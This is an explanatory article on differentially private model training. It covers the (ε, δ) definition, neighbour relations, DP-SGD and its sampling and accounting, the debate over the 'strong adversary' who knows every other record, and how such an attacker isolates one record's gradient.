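# The attacker who knows every other record: worst-case assumptions in differentially private training

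## What does differential privacy promise, and how is a model trained under it?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single record in its input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Census Bureau has since used it for the 2020 census and Google for next-word prediction models. In machine learning, the output is a trained model and the records are its training examples. Most private training uses differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which adds random noise to each update of the model. Researchers usually prove its privacy guarantee against an attacker who already knows every training record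 except the one under attack.

The attack closest to the definition is membership inference, in which someone who has a trained model and a candidate record tries to work out whether the record was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trains a model on its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns the diagnosis. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple attack that computes the model's loss on the candidate, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, and guesses "member" when the loss is below a threshold. An attack's true positive rate is the share of members it correctly labels as members, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. The attack's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false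 positive rate, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attack that never errs.

### The definition

Take a randomised algorithm M and two neighbouring datasets D and D′, meaning datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from M's randomness. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, stress that the datasets stay fixed, so the inequality has to hold for unusual datasets as well as ordinary ones, whatever the source of the data. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, no outcome of training can be more than about 1.1 times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000.

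The term δ allows the privacy guarantee some room to fail. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, use a worst case to explain how small δ has to be. For each record present, an algorithm emits, with probability δ, an output that could not occur without that record. Over n records, the expected number of people exposed outright is δn, so the usual advice is to keep δ well below 1/n. The Gaussian noise used in DP-SGD does not fail this abruptly. For any smaller δ, the guarantee still holds at some larger ε. Ponomareva and colleagues give ε values below 1 as typical for simple database statistics and values up to about 10 as the looser convention in deep learning.

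### Which datasets count as neighbours

"Differ in one record" has three common readings, and the same ε means different things under them. The readings differ in sensitivity, which is the most a computed quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. In DP-SGD, each record in a batch contributes a vector of length at most C to a sum.

Under add/remove, one dataset has a record that the other lacks, so the sum can move by at most C and the datasets differ in size by one. Under substitution, also called replace-one, a different record replaces the original. The sizes match, but the sum can move by up to 2C because the old and new vectors may point in opposite directions. Under zero-out, a blank "ghost" record that contributes nothing replaces the original, so the sizes match and the sum can move by at most C. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility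 Guarantees for DP-SGD*, choose zero-out because, with equal sizes, the random division into batches works identically on both datasets, and the only difference left to detect is one record's contribution. Zero-out is a device for the proof and doesn't require adding ghost records to the training data.

A guarantee under substitution is roughly twice as strong as one with the same ε under add/remove or zero-out, so two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same neighbour relation. The neighbour relation also determines what is protected. Add/remove hides whether a record is present, but an attacker may already know that a person's record is in the data and want to learn its label. The attacker must then distinguish between two datasets that contain different versions of that record, which is a substitution. Pradhan and Honkela (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, built attacks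 of this kind and measured more leakage than the ε reported under add/remove would permit, though never more than the ε computed under substitution would. Since most software reports the add/remove figure, readers who care about attributes will tend to overestimate the protection.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If one person contributes many training examples, a guarantee for each example gives that person much weaker protection. In a calculation by Ponomareva and colleagues, each user contributes up to 20 examples, and training satisfies ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example. The general conversion from per-example to per-user guarantees then gives ε = 40 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ for each user.

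### From ε to attack success

An attacker who sees M's output and wants to know whether the target record was in the data faces a statistical hypothesis test. Claiming that an absent record was present is a false positive, and missing a record that was present is a false negative. Write FPR and FNR for the rates of these errors. Then (ε, δ)-differential privacy holds exactly when every decision rule, on every pair of neighbouring datasets, satisfies both

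FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ and e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

This form of the definition is equivalent but more practical, because an experimenter can estimate error rates but cannot check every set of possible outputs.

Adding the two inequalities gives (FPR + FNR)(1 + e^ε) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The advantage equals 1 − FPR − FNR, so it is at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), the bound that Humphries and colleagues derive. With δ near 0, this is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), about 0.46 at ε = 1. An older bound by Yeom and colleagues, e^ε − 1, is uninformative when ε exceeds 0.69, because it is then above 1 and the advantage can never exceed 1 anyway. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) reports cases in which an attacker reaches the newer bound, so it cannot be improved in general. In those cases, both error rates equal 1/(1 + e^ε), or 27% at ε = 1.

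An attack with 27% false positives is a poor basis for accusing anyone in particular, however. Being confident about a few individuals requires a low false positive rate. If that rate is fixed at 1%, an attack at ε = 1 can find at most 2.7% of members, because the true positive rate cannot exceed e^ε times the false positive rate (plus δ). At ε = 8 that limit is far above 100% and rules out nothing, so the other inequality sets the cap, at 99.97%. Someone who knew only that a training run had ε = 8 could not rule out a nearly perfect attack on it.

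Usually one can know more. Dong and colleagues proposed describing an algorithm by its whole trade-off curve, which gives, for each false positive rate α, the lowest false negative rate that any attacker can reach. Random guessing produces the straight line 1 − α, and the further a curve sags below that line, the easier the datasets are to tell apart. A single (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a curve of straight segments,

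max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε α, e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α)},

and the true curve of an algorithm that satisfies the pair can lie well above it for most values of α.

For Gaussian noise the natural curve is

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is the curve for deciding, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with variance 1. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least that hard. The link to noise is direct: publishing a statistic of sensitivity s with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s/μ satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, and no smaller μ would do. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both error rates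 to about 7%.

Reporting ε alone can exaggerate the danger. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) uses the settings of a 2,000-step DP-SGD run that produced an image classifier with 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on ε and δ alone, an attack with a 10% false positive rate could find over 99.9% of members. The full trade-off curve limits it to 61%, and a Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 matches the full curve almost perfectly. At a false positive rate of 1%, the formula with μ = 1.57 gives a true positive rate of about 22%, while ε = 8 alone allows 99.97%.

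The table below makes the same comparison at other values of ε. The "From ε alone" figures assume δ = 0 and use only the two inequalities. The μ values are those Gomez and colleagues list for a Gaussian mechanism with the given ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, and the last two columns follow from G_μ.

| ε | Greatest advantage, from ε alone | Greatest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from ε alone | Matching μ | Greatest advantage, from μ | Greatest true positive rate at 1% false positives, from μ |
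|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 7.4% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 55% | 0.92 | 0.35 | 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 0.60 | 26% |

Gomez and colleagues want machine-learning papers to report μ instead of ε. Which μ should be treated as equivalent to a familiar ε is partly a matter of choice. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, offer several mappings, each matching μ to ε on a different measure of attack success.

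### One step of DP-SGD

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) adds noise during training, where the algorithm can limit each record's influence directly. A simpler approach would be to train the model normally and add noise to the finished parameters. The paper rejects this because nobody has a useful, tight bound on how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would make the model useless.

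1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N records joins with probability q = L/N, so that L is the expected batch size.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient of the loss at the current parameters, that is, the direction in which the model's error on this record grows fastest.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C, and otherwise leave it alone.
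4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add to every coordinate of the sum independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L.
7. Multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.

Differentially private training clips each record's gradient separately. Ordinary deep learning often clips gradients too, but it can clip just the batch average, which would not bound any one record's contribution. All the gradients in a batch must also be computed with the same parameters. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (van Dijk and Nguyen, 2023) points out that if one record's gradient affected the next record's, a single record could change several terms of the sum, and C would no longer bound its effect.

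The noise is proportional to C, so C cancels out of the privacy calculation and only σ remains. For a record that is certain to be in the batch, one noisy sum satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ under add/remove or zero-out. Under substitution the sensitivity doubles, so μ becomes 2/σ. The textbook *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives the same rule in general form, with μ under substitution corresponding to μ/2 under zero-out. If σ = 1 under add/remove or zero-out, then μ = 1, and an attacker who tolerates 1% false positives would detect the record at most 9% of the time from that one step.

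C does affect accuracy, because a small C distorts many gradients and a large C adds more noise. Batch size also matters. The noise added in step 5 doesn't grow with the batch, but gradients that broadly agree add up, so larger batches have a stronger signal relative to the noise.

### Choosing the batches

Step 1 uses Poisson sampling, in which each record joins each batch independently with probability q. So batch sizes vary, and in one epoch (a nominal pass through the data) a record may appear several times or not at all.

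Random allocation, or balls-and-bins sampling, assigns each record independently to one randomly chosen batch of the M batches in an epoch. Batch sizes still vary, but every record is used exactly once per epoch.

Fixed-size shuffling permutes the dataset and cuts it into batches of equal size. Every record again appears in one batch, but the records' batch assignments depend on one another, because a record that takes a slot in a batch leaves one fewer slot for the others.

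Random batches reduce leakage because a step can reveal something new about the target record only if the record is in that step's batch, and the attacker does not know which steps those are. Suppose the record appears in one of 1,000 batches. Even an attacker who could remove everything except the noise and the record's contribution would see 1,000 noisy numbers, one of which has shifted by 1/σ standard deviations of the noise, at an unknown step. For Poisson sampling and ε up to 1, Abadi and colleagues note that if a step has guarantee (ε, δ) for the records in its batch, its guarantee for the whole dataset is of order qε, with failure probability qδ, where q is the probability that a record is sampled. If each batch holds 1% of the data, the privacy loss per step falls about a hundredfold.

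Models are often trained with a different sampling method from the one assumed in the privacy analysis. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues noted that they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. A decade later, Ertan and van Dijk describe most implementations as still training on shuffled batches while reporting the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. This is a defect because Chua and colleagues have shown that shuffling can give a weaker guarantee than Poisson sampling with the same noise. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) treats random allocation as an analysable substitute for shuffling. Random allocation still uses each record once per epoch but assigns records to batches independently, so batch sizes vary and might themselves reveal information.

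### From one step to a whole training run

Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses the same data. Composition rules combine the privacy losses from these steps into a total. In the simplest rule, the ε's add and the δ's add, so 100 steps at ε = 0.1 give a total of ε = 10. This total is safe but overstates the loss, because the noise in different steps is independent and the attacker is unlikely to be lucky every time. For Gaussian differential privacy, the exact total is the square root of the sum of the squared μ's, so 100 releases with μ = 0.1 together reveal as much as one release with μ = 1. Both rules allow each step to depend on the results of earlier ones, which DP-SGD requires because every gradient depends on the parameters that the previous steps produced.

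Random batches make it harder to add up the privacy loss across training steps. Abadi and colleagues' main theoretical contribution was a better way to calculate the total, called the moments accountant. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best general composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same training run. Numerical accountants have since become so precise for Poisson sampling that Gomez and colleagues treat the results as exact up to rounding error.

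The other property the proof relies on is post-processing. Once an algorithm has released a differentially private output, no one can weaken the guarantee by computing on that output, however much computing power they have, unless they go back to the data. In DP-SGD the private outputs are the noisy gradient sums. The updated parameters, the finished model and its predictions are all computed from those sums, so they add no privacy loss. Using the data again does add to the loss, so if a developer trains twenty models on the same private records and keeps the best, all twenty runs count toward the total.

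Together, the two properties yield a proof that covers the entire sequence of noisy sums, and therefore every intermediate model. Most developers release only the final model. Annamalai and colleagues observe that the standard analysis still assumes the attacker sees the intermediate models, because theorists have only limited ways to prove a stronger guarantee for the final model alone.

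## Does the definition really assume an attacker who knows all the other records?

The inequality that defines differential privacy compares the outputs of training on two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and must hold for every such pair. It does not mention an attacker, who enters only when someone asks what the inequality protects against. The limits on false positives and false negatives apply even to a person who has complete copies of D and D′ and must work out which one a model was trained on, because these limits hold for each pair separately, whatever the guesser knows about it. This person is the strong adversary, who knows every record the two datasets share and the one record on which they differ, but not whether that target record was used in training.

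*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) proves that differential privacy is equivalent to a definition that fixes all the other records, gives the target record either of two values, and compares the probabilities of each output. Differential privacy at level ε is therefore exactly what is needed to hold an attacker who knows every other record to level ε. Some researchers treat this attacker as a hidden assumption. The paper quotes Cuff and Yu (2016), who call the "strong adversary assumption" implicit in the definition. If it were an assumption in the ordinary sense, the guarantee would lapse whenever the attacker knew less. The equivalence doesn't imply that, but it leaves open how well differential privacy protects against other attackers.

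### The informed adversary of 2006

The idea of an attacker who has nearly all the data is older than the definition. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006, under the name ε-indistinguishability, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. They noted that earlier papers on noisy database queries had proved security against "informed adversaries", and explained the term as "an adversary with knowledge of the entire database except a single row".

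The earlier papers gave the attacker all the other rows to separate what a study shows about people in general from what it leaks about one of them. Suppose a medical database shows that smoking goes with heart disease. Anyone who knows that a certain man smokes can now make a better guess about his heart. Dwork and colleagues did not regard this as a violation of his privacy, since learning such correlations is the purpose of a study. An attacker who already has all the other rows can find the correlation there, so anything further must come from the man's own row.

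Comparing two databases directly made this device unnecessary. The 2006 paper states that the new formulation gives indistinguishability against an adversary with "any amount of prior knowledge". This limits how well such an adversary can tell neighbouring databases apart, but not everything the adversary might conclude about a person.

An appendix to the paper keeps the informed adversary as a way to interpret the definition. This adversary knows n − k of the n entries and tries to learn the rest. The number k measures her remaining uncertainty, and k = 1 gives the strong adversary. Dwork and colleagues consider how much the output can change the probability she assigns to a "yes" answer to a yes-or-no question about the database. They prove that a mechanism is ε-indistinguishable if and only if, for k = 1, this probability changes by at most a factor of e^ε for every question and every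 prior belief about the missing entry.

By Bayes' rule, the factor equals the probability of the output given a yes, divided by its overall probability. Both are averages over the databases that fit what she knows. If she lacks only one entry, any two of those databases are neighbours, so the probabilities in the averages differ by at most a factor of e^ε. If she lacks k entries, two of the databases can differ in k places and the same argument gives only e^(kε), so on this measure the guarantee is strongest against the attacker who knows the most.

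### What the attacker knows and what stays secret

"Knows everything else" is slightly too generous a description. For a model trained with DP-SGD, the strong adversary's knowledge has definite limits.

| Item | Does the strong adversary know it? | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm, including σ, C and the sampling rate | Yes | The guarantee does not depend on keeping the method secret |
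| Every other record | Yes | The attacker can compute those records' gradients and subtract them |
| The target record's content | Yes, when the question is membership | The attacker can compute what the record would contribute |
| Whether the target record was in the training data | No | This is what the attack tries to establish |
| The noise | No | Anyone who knew it could subtract it and see the exact sum |
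| Which batches the target record joined | No | Anyone who knew could ignore all the other steps, which would undo the benefit of random sampling |

The definition sets no limit on the attacker's computing power. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) says the guarantee withstands "unlimited side knowledge", because differential privacy measures how much an algorithm leaks and is not a property of the data. That side knowledge has to exclude the secrets in the table, since someone who hears from an employee that a record was in the training set has no need to attack the model.

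The attacker knows the target record's contents in only some versions of the attack. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has every other record but only a probability distribution over what the last one contains. This setup fits someone who wants to learn a diagnosis, while a membership test fits someone who already has the full record and wants to know whether a clinic used it.

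Noise can fail to protect people even if nobody reveals it. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (Fu and Wang, 2026) examines systems where several servers jointly compute a noisy sum without any of them seeing the data. Many of these systems draw a standard noise value on a grid of fixed precision, then multiply it by a public number s. With s = 2, the noise is always an even number of grid steps. If the true sums for D and D′ differ by one grid step, their possible outputs never overlap. An attacker who knows both sums and which values the noise can take can then tell which dataset the servers used, without being told the noise value. Fu and Wang attacked two published systems this way, one for clustering and one for training a model across many parties, and succeeded almost every time when s was 2 or more.

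### Reasons for granting so much

Nobody can list in advance what attackers will find elsewhere. Slides from the course Data Responsibly describe how Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers in 2006. The company had removed the names, and it assured customers that they probably could not identify their own records even if they knew all their ratings and dates. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that an attacker needs far less information. They matched the anonymous records to incomplete but public film ratings on another site. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* notes that even the approximate dates on which someone watched a few films can be useful to an attacker, and a sibling or co-worker might know those. Netflix could not have listed all such knowledge before the release, and neither can the developers of a trained model,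 because the auxiliary data keeps growing after the model is public. A proof that assumes the attacker already has all the other records does not depend on such a list.

A guarantee against the strong adversary also limits attackers who know less, at least for the membership test. Write R for the other records and z for the target, and suppose the attacker is unsure about R and gives each possibility a weight w(R). For every R,

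Pr[M(R + z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(R) ∈ S] + δ.

Multiplying both sides by w(R) and summing over all possible R gives the same inequality, with the same ε and δ, for the averaged probabilities, because the weights sum to 1. The uncertain attacker has only these averages to work with. Kulynych and colleagues concede that the strong adversary might seem excessive, but defend the assumption because the resulting bound also holds for every weaker attacker. They add that it covers data poisoning, in which the attacker has planted some of the records, since an attacker who knows the whole partial dataset also knows the planted part.

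The third reason is composition. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) argue in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* that privacy schemes should hold up alongside other releases that their designers never considered, because otherwise nobody could design one release without studying all the rest. An attacker can use each release as auxiliary knowledge against the next. The 2006 proof for sequences of queries fixes all the earlier answers, bounds the probability ratio for the next answer, and multiplies the ratios. Each bound holds whatever the earlier answers revealed. DP-SGD needs this because an attacker who watches thousands of noisy updates knows much more at the end than at the start, so a guarantee that depended on the attacker's ignorance would weaken with every step.

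### When an attacker who knows less learns more

The averaging argument requires the weights w(R) to be the same whether or not the target record is in the data, and whatever it contains. This condition fails when records are related. For example, someone who learns that a woman is ill should raise the probability that the people she lives with are ill too.

Tschantz and colleagues borrow an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala in which a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both answer a health survey. Suppose they live together and a contagious illness is going round. Each is equally likely to be ill or well, and their answers match nine times out of ten. A third, unrelated person also answers. The survey publishes the number of ill people plus Laplace noise with ε = 1, so the probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e for each unit away from zero. The attacker knows the third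 person's answer and subtracts it from the published number.

Suppose the number left after the subtraction is 2 or more, as it will be half the time when both are ill. Such a number becomes e times as likely each time the true count rises by one, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 2. An attacker who knows Byron's answer is choosing between two counts that differ by one, so the odds that Ada is ill rise by a factor of e, or 2.7. An attacker who knows nothing about Byron has to average over his possible answers. The likelihood of the output is then proportional to 0.9e² + 0.1e, about 6.92, if Ada is ill, and to 0.1e + 0.9, about 1.17, if she is well, so the odds rise by a factor of 5.9.

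| What the attacker knows about Byron | Probability that Ada is ill, before | Probability after | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 85.5% | 5.9 times |
| He is ill | 90% | 96.1% | 2.7 times |
| He is well | 10% | 23.2% | 2.7 times |

The attacker who knows that Byron is ill ends up most certain about Ada, but most of that certainty came from knowing about Byron. The uninformed attacker learned more from the output itself. If the two answers always matched, an attacker who knew Byron's answer would learn nothing about Ada from the survey, while one who didn't could see the odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4.

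The limit on what an attacker can infer about a person rises with the number of people whose records are correlated with theirs. Ghosh and Kleinberg show in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) that when records are independent given what the attacker knows, this limit is the ε of the differential privacy guarantee. For identical twins it is 2ε, and if all n people's records are perfectly correlated it can reach nε. If four housemates are always ill together, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that one of them is ill could therefore become 98% sure at ε = 1, compared with at most 73% if their records were independent.

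Tschantz and colleagues therefore call the name "strong adversary" misleading. Which attacker learns more depends on the release. A survey total makes sense to anyone and can tell an outsider something an insider already knows. A noisy gradient sum means little without the other records, so the better-informed attacker usually learns more from it. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) finds that a mechanism can leak noticeably less than ε when the attacker is very unsure about the dataset.

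### What the guarantee means when records are related

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala concluded in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that differential privacy needs an assumption about the data. In their view, a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part, and a person's record contains all of that evidence only if the records are independent. In their example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become friends. Deleting Bob's account and links leaves their friendship in the data, even though it exists because of Bob.

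Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proved that without assumptions about how the data arose and what the attacker knows, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness at all (Machanavajjhala's lecture slides for Duke University, 2012). A method counts as useful here even if it only gives different outputs on a few particular datasets. Protecting against every possible correlation would require the e^ε bound to hold between any two datasets, not just between neighbours, a definition they named free-lunch privacy. For a count over a million people at ε = 1, the noise would then need a scale of a million instead of 1.

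Defenders of differential privacy accept the theorem but reject the conclusion. As Tschantz and colleagues recount, Dwork wrote in 2006 that a bad disclosure could still happen, but that the presence of the person's own data would not cause it. Frank McSherry, another of the definition's inventors, distinguished secrets that come from a person from secrets about a person, and argued that people should expect control only over the first. He pointed out that preventing inferences about people in general would also prevent science. The dispute resumed in 2016 over Princeton CITP's *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post about a paper claiming that differentially private mechanisms assume independent records. McSherry replied in the comments that this was false.

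McSherry was right on the narrow point, because the inequality holds whether or not the data are correlated. By 2014 Kifer and Machanavajjhala had worded their claim more carefully, saying that when records are correlated, some differentially private algorithms leak more than is allowed by a particular standard, which limits how far an attacker's odds may move. That claim is correct, and Ada and Byron are an example.

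Kasiviswanathan and Smith offer a different standard, which differential privacy can meet whatever the attacker believed beforehand. They compare the attacker's beliefs after the release with what the same output would have led the attacker to believe if a default value had replaced the person's record. They don't compare beliefs before and after the release, because no useful study could pass that test. If a study shows that smoking causes lung disease, an insurer will raise the premiums of every smoker, including those who never took part. In the household, if the default is "well", the attacker who knows nothing about Byron would reach 68.5% for Ada, entirely from Byron's answer. With her real answer included, the figure is 85.5%, so her participation accounts for 17 points of the 35.5-point rise.

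This comparison holds even when records are correlated, because both sets of beliefs start from the same prior. Replacing one record changes the probability of the output by at most a factor of e^ε for each possible dataset. The denominator in Bayes' rule also changes by at most a factor of e^ε. So the probability the attacker assigns to any dataset changes by at most a factor of e^(2ε), whatever the prior.

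The version for (ε, δ)-differential privacy is much weaker. It limits the distance between the two sets of beliefs to e^(3ε) − 1 plus a term that grows with δ, which exceeds the maximum possible distance of 1 once ε is above 0.23. The upper bound on the probability that this limit fails is 4√(nδ), which is also above 1 for n = 50,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵. At the settings common in deep learning, the theorem therefore places no limit on the distance. The Bayesian account explains what the guarantee means but doesn't usefully quantify it.

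*Relations among different privacy notions*, a 2019 reply, objects that this standard "may not work well under correlated tuples" (records) and proposes a stricter version that takes the correlations into account. In the household, for example, blanking out Ada's answer leaves Byron's in place, and the attacker still gets to 68.5%. Whether that is a failure depends on what one wanted from the standard. Ada cannot prevent the inference by staying out of the survey, and a standard that forbade the inference would have to restrict what the survey may reveal about Byron.

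The causal reading by Tschantz and colleagues explains why two groups of experts could disagree about a precise definition. Seeing "ill" on Ada's form is evidence about Byron, but changing her form in the database from "well" to "ill" is not, because the change affects neither his health nor his form. Tschantz and colleagues compare this change to pausing a program in a debugger and overwriting one variable. Under differential privacy, for every population and every pair of values, overwriting one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This property is equivalent to the definition, with the same ε. It doesn't require the records to be independent, because overwriting Ada's form leaves the weights w(R) on the other records unchanged, and the averaging argument required only that.

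The guarantee covers the record a person submits, not the fact that the record describes. In the original example the disease is genetic, so changing Ada's health would mean changing her genes, and that would change her son's genes too. Both forms would then differ, and the effect on the output could reach 2ε.

Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge what this leaves out. Other researchers have trained a neural network to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Had they trained it with differential privacy, each participant would know that their own photograph hardly affected the result, but anyone could still run the model on a picture of anyone, participant or not. Refusing to take part would not help, so a person who objected to the model would have to persuade many others to refuse. One could also demand a limit on all the effects of Bob's joining the network, including the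 friendship he brought about, but that would require a causal model of how people make friends.

### Definitional or unrealistic?

Researchers disagree about whether knowing all the other records is too strong an assumption. In 2024 Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, wrote that a guarantee against such an attacker "may be overkill", since attackers rarely know every record in a dataset except one. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) likewise treats this attacker as the strongest one worth considering and observes that real ones mostly know less. The sceptics' best example is in Damien Desfontaines's thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. Electoral authorities publish exact vote counts without adding noise, and hardly anyone worries, because no realistic attacker knows how everybody else voted. But weakening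 the assumption is harder than it looks, because the thesis also finds that existing definitions for attackers with partial knowledge have fundamental flaws when records are correlated.

Fu and Wang take the opposite view. They call knowing the neighbouring pair "the definitional assumption rather than a strong one", because the guarantee must hold against someone who has both datasets.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Lowy and colleagues ask who is likely to attack, while Fu and Wang ask what an algorithm must withstand before anyone may call it differentially private. Doubts that a real attacker would know every other record can justify accepting a larger ε, but not reporting a smaller one or excusing an implementation that fails the test. For example, someone who knew neither of the two possible sums could not have exploited the gaps in the grid as Fu and Wang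 did, so the systems with flawed noise generators might have looked safe in a trial against ordinary attackers. They still did not provide the ε their designers stated, and anyone who later learned the two sums could use the flaw on outputs already published.

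## What is the attacker given during training, and how does it isolate one record?

An attacker who knows every other training record also needs something to compare those records with. DP-SGD provides it at every step, because each update comes from a sum of clipped gradients, and anyone who knows a sum and all but one of its terms can work out the last. Noise is added to the sum, so the attacker can only estimate that term. How accurate the estimate can be depends on what else the attacker has, which papers on DP-SGD usually leave implicit. Ertan and van Dijk state it explicitly for two attackers.

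### The practical and the worst-case adversary

The practical adversary is an eavesdropper. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data, and each device sends its updates to a central server. Someone who intercepts this traffic sees, at step j, the noisy average

G̃_j = (1/|S_j|) · (sum of the clipped gradients in batch S_j + noise),

where |S_j| is the batch size. The eavesdropper sees no individual gradients and none of the intermediate calculations.

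The worst-case adversary sees the same messages and also knows the batch size |S_j| and the partial gradient sum P_j at every step. Ertan and van Dijk assume the batch size is public or readable from metadata. P_j is the sum of all the clipped gradients in the batch except the target's.

These assumptions go with zero-out adjacency, where a ghost record keeps the batch sizes equal. Without the ghost record, an attacker who knew the batch size and could count the other records in the batch could tell whether the target record was there without looking at any gradients.

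### Undoing the average and subtracting the rest

The worst-case adversary multiplies the update by the batch size and subtracts the partial sum:

Z_j = |S_j| · G̃_j − P_j.

If the dataset contains the ghost, the residual Z_j is pure noise. If it contains the real target, Z_j is the same kind of noise, plus the target's clipped gradient whenever the target is in batch j. Ertan and van Dijk state this as a proposition, and the line of algebra above proves it. The residual no longer depends on the other records or on how many of them were in the batch. Multiplying by the batch size restores the noise to its original scale, σC.

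The attacker needs the actual batch size only if the training code divides by it, as in Ertan and van Dijk's description of the algorithm. The original DP-SGD divides by the expected batch size L, a fixed setting the attacker already knows, and Ertan and van Dijk do the same in their experiments with Poisson sampling. In their later paper on random allocation, van Dijk and Ertan analyse the noisy sums directly, reasoning that dividing by a public constant reveals nothing new. One subtraction then isolates the target, and they do not tell the attacker the batch sizes, which are random under random allocation.

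Opacus, Meta's library for differentially private training, has changed its divisor between releases. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that version 0.13.0 divided by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 to 1.4 by the expected size, and version 1.5 by the expected size rounded down. They argue that the division can itself weaken the guarantee, because under add/remove the expected size depends on how many records the dataset has. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) avoids that dependence by computing the divisor from a published upper limit on the number of records, which is the same whether or not the target was used.

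### Where the partial sums come from

An attacker who has the other records could calculate the partial sums, given the initial model, the training settings and a list of which known records went into each batch:

1. Compute the gradient of each known record in the first batch at the initial parameters.
2. Clip these gradients and add them up, which gives P_1.
3. Apply the released update to the initial model to get the parameters for the second step.
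4. Repeat with the second batch, and so on to the end of training.

The attacker has to follow the run in this order and cannot compute the sums in advance, because P_2 depends on the parameters at step 2, which depend on the noise drawn at step 1 and perhaps on the target's gradient. This requires no extra access. *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping* (van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) points out that anyone who observes the updates can also compute the model used at each step. In the hidden-state setting, where the attacker sees only the finished model, the procedure fails at step 3.

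The attacker would also have to know any other randomness that affects the gradients, such as random cropping of training images. Van Dijk and Nguyen therefore give their attacker all the randomness that the algorithm uses before it adds the Gaussian noise, and let the attacker replay much of the sampling.

Ertan and van Dijk give the attacker the sums directly, so their proof doesn't need to explain how the attacker obtained the data, reconstructed the batches or reproduced the cropping. They also avoid giving the attacker the list of batches. Under fixed-size shuffling, that list would show one batch with a free slot, which must be the target's. Whether it is harmless to give the attacker the sums depends on how the batches were drawn.

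### From a million coordinates to one

The residual Z_j has one coordinate per model parameter. With C = σ = 1 and a million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, while the target's gradient has a length of at most 1. An attacker who looked only at the length of the residual would learn almost nothing.

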